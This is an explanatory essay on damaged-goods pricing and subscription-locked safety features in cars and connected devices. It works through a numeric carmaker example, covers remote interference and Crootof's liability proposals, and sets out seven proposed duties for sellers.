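In 1990 IBM released a cheaper laser printer that ran at half the speed of its standard one. PC Magazine discovered that the two were identical except for a few chips IBM had added to slow the cheaper one down (University of Groningen, *Damaged goods*, 2017). Deneckere and McAfee gave such products their name in *Damaged Goods* (1996), which showed that a manufacturer may damage part of its own output to charge buyers different prices, and that this can leave the seller and every buyer better off.

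In an invented example, a carmaker with no close rival spends $18,000 to build each car. Every car contains an emergency brake that recognises pedestrians, which the carmaker can switch off at no cost. 100 keen buyers would each pay up to $24,000 for the car with the brake and $20,500 without it, while 100 budget buyers would each pay up to $20,000 with the brake and $19,500 without it.

If the carmaker sells only the full car, it profits most by charging $24,000, even though it loses the budget buyers. It makes $6,000 on each of 100 cars, or $600,000. At $20,000 it would sell 200 cars but make only $2,000 on each, or $400,000.

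Now the carmaker also offers the car with the brake switched off, for $19,500. The budget buyers take it. The keen buyers are tempted too, because this version is worth $20,500 to them, $1,000 more than its price. To keep them buying the full car, the carmaker has to cut its price to $23,000 (strictly, a dollar less). It then earns $500,000 from the keen buyers and $150,000 from the budget buyers. Profit is up, the keen buyers save $1,000 each, and 100 more people have a car. The only waste is that 100 working brakes, each worth $500 to the car's owner, sit unused.

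The same tactic does harm if there are 300 budget buyers instead of 100. If the carmaker could sell only one version, it would sell the full car to everybody at $20,000. Offering two versions lets it charge the keen buyers $3,000 more and switch off 300 brakes that would otherwise have worked.

| Budget buyers | Versions sold | Price with the brake | Price without | Cars sold | Brakes switched off | Profit |
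|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | One | $24,000 | – | 100 | 0 | $600,000 |
| 100 | Two | $23,000 | $19,500 | 200 | 100 | $650,000 |
| 300 | One | $20,000 | – | 400 | 0 | $800,000 |
| 300 | Two | $23,000 | $19,500 | 400 | 300 | $950,000 |

The effect on society depends on whether the cheaper version brings in new customers. In *£ecture$ on Pri¢ing*, McAfee (2006) gives the general rule that selling a single product at different prices can benefit society only if total sales rise.

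McAfee (2007), in *Pricing Damaged Goods*, also worked out when the tactic is profitable. It fails if every buyer would lose the same proportion of the product's value, but works when the people who value the product most lose a larger share than the others, as the keen buyers do here. So a seller has the strongest reason to lock functions that well-off customers care about far more than budget customers do. McAfee also assumes that the seller has some market power. If several companies could build the same car for $18,000, competition would push the price towards that figure and nobody would bother to sell a version with the brake disabled.

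### Counting the people outside the car

The buyers in the example consider only what the brake is worth to them, and pedestrians have no say in the choice. Suppose a car without the brake does an average of $2,000 of harm to other people over its life, and the brake cuts this to $500.

In the market with 300 budget buyers, counting the harm to people outside the cars raises the overall loss from selling two versions from $150,000 to $600,000. The carmaker earns an extra $150,000, but the keen buyers pay $300,000 more in total and people outside the cars suffer $450,000 more harm.

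In the market with 100 budget buyers, the answer depends on how those people would otherwise have travelled. If they would have kept old cars that lack the brake, the cheap version adds no danger and the original defence holds. If they would have taken the bus, each cheap car creates $1,500 of value for its buyer and maker and $2,000 of harm to others, so the extra sales do more harm than good.

A rule that every car must have a working brake would completely fix the problem in the second market, because the carmaker would go back to selling the full car to all 400 buyers at $20,000. In the first market, the same rule would return the price to $24,000, and the budget buyers would not buy the car. This is the serious economic objection to free safety functions, and it applies mainly to cars whose makers face little competition and have few budget customers. It is probably weak for mass-market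 cars, which have several similar rivals.

Security logs in cloud services are like the brake because they also protect other customers. Heated seats help only the person sitting in them, so the original example needs no correction.

### After the purchase

The buyers so far knew the terms of both versions when they chose. A buyer who has paid $23,000 for the full car is in a weaker position if the carmaker can still switch off the brake remotely. The brake is worth $3,500 to that buyer, so if the carmaker switched it off and offered to sell it back, the buyer would pay up to $3,500 rather than go without. No other company could supply the brake, and replacing the car would mean selling it at a loss and shopping for another. Economists call this a *hold-up*.

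Companies have also used this leverage for purposes other than collecting money. In 2017 the speaker maker Sonos told customers that their products might "cease to function" over time if they refused its new privacy policy, according to *The Internet of Torts* (Crootof 2019). The maker of Garadget, a connected garage door opener, cut off a customer's access to its server after he left an angry comment and a one-star review.

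A buyer could guard against this by insisting on a lower price up front, but would need information that sellers rarely give. They would also have to estimate how the company will behave in eight years, under managers who may not work there yet.

### What buyers will pay for

In a survey of car buyers by the research firm Cox Automotive around 2022, reported in AARP's *Will You Have to Start Paying Subscription Services for Your Car?*, 75% expected features to be included in the purchase price, and 25% were willing to pay extra later. Heated or cooled seats were not worth a monthly fee to 92%. Some would pay up to $25 a month for more power, and some would pay for stolen-vehicle tracking.

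Kathleen Rizk of the research firm J.D. Power told Automotive News that drivers feel they have "already spent a lot of money" on the car and resent further charges. But according to Stumpf's *Car Buyers Don't Like Subscriptions*, GM had 620,000 Super Cruise subscribers at the end of 2025 and took in $235 million from them that year. GM expects $400 million in 2026. People who object to fees in general in surveys may still pay one for a function they use every day.

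None of these figures shows what a safety function is worth. Stolen-vehicle tracking comes closest, but people surveyed about it are probably thinking of the car rather than a child in the back seat. Willingness to pay also depends on income, so a driver who lets crash notification lapse because $8 a month is too much may value surviving a crash as highly as a driver who keeps it.

### The carmakers' arguments

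Carmakers first defend the fees by pointing to continuing costs. Crash notification and some hands-free systems do have such costs, but customers don't necessarily have to pay monthly, since GM and Hyundai now include crash notification with their new cars. Continuing costs also don't justify a fee for a function that runs entirely on parts the customer already owns.

Tyson Jominy of J.D. Power told AARP that features on demand give later owners a choice, whereas a car's second owner is normally stuck with whatever the first one ordered. A driver who buys a ten-year-old car with ordinary headlights benefits from being able to get better ones the same day. A single payment that stays with the car would give the same choice, though, and the owner couldn't lose the headlights when a bank card expires. Monthly payment is better only for someone who wants the function briefly.

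The argument that subscriptions support development is harder to judge. Jominy calls improving functions such as adaptive cruise control "very costly", and a carmaker that has already been paid has less reason to keep improving them. Yet carmakers do improve functions they don't rent out. Crootof notes that Tesla shortened the Model 3's stopping distance by 19 feet with an over-the-air update after Consumer Reports criticised it in 2018. Emergency braking also improved from one generation of cars to the next while it was standard equipment.

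Shapiro and Forelle report that some carmakers have projected more than $15,000 in subscription income per vehicle, which is hard to explain as the cost of maintaining software. They also argue that carmakers don't need paywalls to deliver the safety advances they cite. That is true of functions the car already has, but less clearly true of a system such as supervised city driving, on which companies are still spending heavily.

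### The consumer groups' arguments

Consumer Reports and U.S. PIRG (2024), a testing organisation and a federation of consumer advocacy groups, wrote to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices. They argued that it is in many cases unfair and deceptive for companies to move features behind a subscription after the sale, or to disable connected devices that people have bought.

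One of their examples is the Snoo, a $1,695 connected bassinet. In June 2024 its maker, Happiest Baby, announced that features such as sleep tracking and a weaning mode would soon be part of a service costing $19.99 a month. Existing owners could keep the features, but anyone who bought a bassinet from them would have to pay. Parents outgrow a bassinet within months and often resell it, so the change took away part of what the first buyers had paid for, even though their own bassinets worked as before.

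The groups' complaint is strongest in cases like this, where the terms changed after the sale, and weaker where the function was off from the start. In the worked example, the budget buyer paid $3,500 less than the keen buyer because the brake was off. A buyer who knew that has no obvious claim to a free brake, even though many people feel that they have paid for any part that is physically in their car, so the argument for providing one has to be based on the pedestrian's safety.

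Keith Barry, a writer and editor at Consumer Reports, told AARP that carmakers should never charge separately for necessary safety features, but he counted adaptive cruise control and lane centering as conveniences. His classification is consistent with the crash research on partial automation.

Carmakers can also reply that no company can support a product forever, and that promises of long support raise its price. The groups accept part of this argument. In their letter, they praise the thermostat maker Ecobee, which supported its first model for 16 years and left it able to control the heating after support ended.

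### Crootof's case for wider liability

Rebecca Crootof, a law professor at the University of Richmond, examines what happens when a company injures somebody by switching something off. She calls any such change made from a distance *remote interference*, and argues that contract law and tort law (the law of compensation for injuries) together protect the company from liability.

Companies disclose in their terms of service that they may change or stop a product, and in most places this notice is enough to make the interference lawful. Other terms limit what the customer can recover. Amazon's 2018 terms for its Alexa assistant capped the liability of its licensors and service providers at $50, and Google's Nest limited its own liability to twice what the customer had paid. The only remedy for a customer who objected to Nest's automatic updates was to stop using the product.

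Tort law normally protects people whom a contract leaves exposed, but it fits these injuries badly. American product liability covers faulty design, faulty manufacture and inadequate warnings. A well-built car whose maker switches off a safety feature five years later has none of these faults in the usual sense. A negligence claim needs a duty of care, and courts haven't settled whether a company owes one when it ends a service. The company can also blame someone else for the injury, such as the thief or the other driver.

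Crootof acknowledges that liability waivers do not always protect companies. Louisiana, Montana and Virginia refuse to enforce contracts that waive liability for future physical injuries, and American commercial law presumes that such a waiver is unfair when consumer goods cause the injury. She also accepts that remote control has benefits, including easier credit and fewer visits by repossession agents, which can turn violent.

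Her remedies would make the company answer for foreseeable injuries:

- Courts would presume that a company can't waive liability for physical harm from its own remote interference.
- Every sale would carry an implied promise to interfere only when it is reasonably safe.
- Product liability would gain a fourth kind of fault, the *interference defect*, for interference that makes a device dangerous or disables a critical service people rely on.
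- Companies would have to warn customers close to the time of a shutdown, state the reason and provide a way to dispute it.
- Makers of implants, alarms and similar products would owe their users a duty of loyalty, as doctors and lawyers do.

The standard of liability would depend on why the company changed the product. A company that altered a product for its own benefit might be liable even if it was not careless, while one that acted to protect users or obey a new regulation would face a more lenient test. In a shorter essay, *Accountability for the Internet of Torts*, Crootof suggests that companies might also have to go through the state before disabling a device, as lenders sometimes must before repossessing property.

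She expects companies to avoid the implied promise by putting a weaker one in their contracts, so it may help only for a time. The interference defect looks more durable. It would have given parents a claim against Dexcom if a child had been harmed during the 2019 outage, and it resembles the rule Europe has now adopted for faults under a maker's continuing control.

All of this depends on someone being injured and then suing. She acknowledges that a missed payment is also the hardest case for her approach, because the customer usually knows that a service stops if they stop paying.

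### Cutting the tether

Hoofnagle and colleagues are concerned more with the relationship between company and customer than with injuries. A company with a permanent link to its product can enforce its terms through software, without going to court. The customer becomes like a visitor to an amusement park, where one seller sets every price.

Perzanowski, one of the three, summarised their proposals in Case Western Reserve University's *Living in a 'tethered' economy* (2020). Customers should have the right to repair and repurpose their devices, and to know beforehand how long a device will last. They should also be able to disconnect the device from the seller. Sellers should not be able to use customers' private activities to pressure them.

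The last of these would be very useful to an owner whose car is about to lose a function through an update, but giving it to everyone without conditions would be dangerous. An owner who had disconnected a Peloton treadmill, for instance, would never have received its passcode lock. A workable right would let owners refuse changes that remove functions while still accepting safety repairs. The seller would have to send the two separately, as the EU's Cyber Resilience Act already requires for security updates where technically feasible.

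### How long will it work?

Buyers could plan better if sellers said how long they would support a product. FTC staff looked up 184 connected products, including phones, appliances and health monitors, for *Smart Device Makers' Failure to Provide Software Updates May Leave You Smarting* (November 2024). Nearly 89% of the manufacturers' web pages for these products did not disclose how long software updates would continue.

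According to Mondaq's *FTC Report on Product Support for Smart Devices Suggests Future Enforcement Push*, FTC staff suggested that silence about product support could, depending on the facts, violate federal warranty law or the general ban on unfair and deceptive practices. The staff paper is not binding.

Consumer Reports had found much the same among 22 makers of household appliances. Only IKEA, GE and Fisher & Paykel gave a set period for updates, while four more promised updates without saying for how long. Consumer Reports and U.S. PIRG therefore asked the FTC for a minimum support date on the packaging, and for the expected lifespans of cars and large appliances to match the hardware. They also asked that the main function keep working offline, so that an e-bike starts and an oven heats whatever happens to the server. Finally, they asked for tools to reuse abandoned products, legal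 protection for other companies that make such tools, and a programme to encourage longer-lasting designs.

In March 2025 the two groups, with the Secure Resilient Future Foundation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, turned the disclosure request into a model bill for legislatures. Consumer Reports' *Model Connected Consumer Product End of Life Disclosure Act* (2025) would make manufacturers disclose how long they will provide the technical support, security updates and bug fixes a product needs to work securely. Internet providers would have to remove the routers they supplied once support for them ended, according to Consumer Reports' *The Connected Consumer Product End of Life Disclosure Law* (2025). The same summary reports a December 2024 survey in which 72% of Americans who had bought smart devices wanted mandatory disclosure, though the question didn't mention any cost, which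 made it easier to agree.

Legislators in Massachusetts and California have introduced bills based on the model. A similar New York bill from February 2026 advanced to its third reading in the Assembly, according to the New York State Senate's website. All of these bills would make companies state a date, but a company could comply by stating a very early one.

### Seven duties

Consumer groups, legal scholars and existing rules in various places each supply some of the following duties, and no law combines them all.

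#### A free safety minimum

The seller would have to leave certain functions on for every owner, whether or not they pay. For a function that runs on the car's own parts, the cost is the seller's lost income plus any price increase for budget buyers. Crash notification costs more to keep running, though several brands already cover that cost.

The main objection to this duty is that nobody can agree on which features it should cover. Crash evidence would settle much of that disagreement. Emergency braking should be covered, lane centering should not be at present, and automatic high beams need better evidence about what happens when a driver loses them. The duty would have prevented Peloton from making the passcode for its treadmill lock depend on a paid membership.

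#### Notice before a change

Sending a message costs almost nothing, but waiting 30 days to fix a dangerous fault can put people at risk, and announcing a security hole early helps attackers. An exception for urgent repairs deals with both problems, provided that the company explains the change on the day it makes it.

Even two weeks' notice in August 2025 would have let people who relied on GPT-4o for comfort save their conversations and try the replacement.

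#### No shutdown during use

Klim's airbag vest already keeps working until the end of a ride if the grace period runs out partway through, so delaying a shutoff this way is technically feasible. The company would provide a few hours of unpaid service at most.

Defining use is harder. A glucose monitor is always in use, so under a strict rule its maker could never end the service. For products that are worn or run continuously, the duty would have to become a minimum warning period with a safe moment to switch. A company must also remain free to stop a function immediately when keeping it running is more dangerous than losing it. If T. Candice Smith's disputed account of her car shutting off on a Nevada motorway is right, this duty would have made her lender responsible, whether the signal or the wiring was at fault.

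#### An emergency override

In 2017 Tesla was selling a car with a 75 kWh battery that software limited to 60 kWh. When Florida drivers had to evacuate that year, Tesla remotely unlocked the full capacity of their batteries, the University of Groningen reported. The response was quick and humane, but it depended on Tesla noticing the emergency, so a family fleeing a house fire would not have had the same help.

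An override that the owner controls would cover private emergencies too. Sellers would lose some income to owners who invent emergencies, but allowing only a few uses a year and billing for them afterwards would prevent most of the abuse. Sellers could still sue owners who repeatedly cheat. With an override, the Las Vegas mother whose lender had disabled her car could have driven her daughter to hospital and settled the debt later. Similarly, a company that holds location data could give it to the police first and send the invoice later.

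#### Transfer on resale

A function bought with a single payment would stay with the product when it is resold. Sellers could no longer charge the next owner for it, but they would recover part of the lost revenue because buyers will pay more for a function they can pass on.

Some customers would also object to a rule that ties a feature to the car, since a driver who paid $8,000 for Full Self-Driving may prefer to transfer it to the next car. The law could let the first owner choose, as long as the advertisement for the used car states which functions will remain. A monthly plan would end with the sale, and the seller would have to tell the new owner. Alec would have kept the functions on his used Model S, since Tesla's paperwork listed them.

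#### A stated support period

The company would commit to keeping the safety functions working until a stated date, along with any server or modem they need. This costs more than a promise of security patches, because the company takes on the risk that a phone network will close. It would either pay for replacement modems or build in newer ones.

Companies might respond by setting early end dates and raising prices. Shoppers could at least compare those dates, which they can't do now, and a legal minimum for cars could be based on how long they actually stay in use. A duty to state the end date would have required Nissan to tell buyers of the 2016 Maxima how long its crash alerts would last. Nissan might well have fitted a 4G modem rather than print a date only a few years away.

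#### A plan for the company's failure

This duty is the hardest to enforce, since a bankrupt company can't keep its promises. Crootof concedes that a court order to keep a service going makes less sense when the company is closing that part of its business. The plan therefore has to exist beforehand, with the money held where creditors can't take it.

For a cheap device, the plan might be a final update that lets it run without the server, or published tools that let someone else take over. An implant needs spare parts and trained people. If Second Sight had put 5% of each Argus II's $150,000 price into a separate trust, 350 implants would have raised about $2.6 million. That might have paid a small team to repair processors for some years, though it would not have funded new software.

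Opponents argue that start-ups are often the only companies willing to build such devices, and that extra costs could stop them. If those costs had kept the Argus II off the market, it would have helped nobody. But people agreed to eye surgery partly because they were promised support, and 5% would add little to a price that health insurers were already paying. Regulators could start with implants, which patients can't simply return, and exempt the makers of light bulbs and barbecue thermometers.
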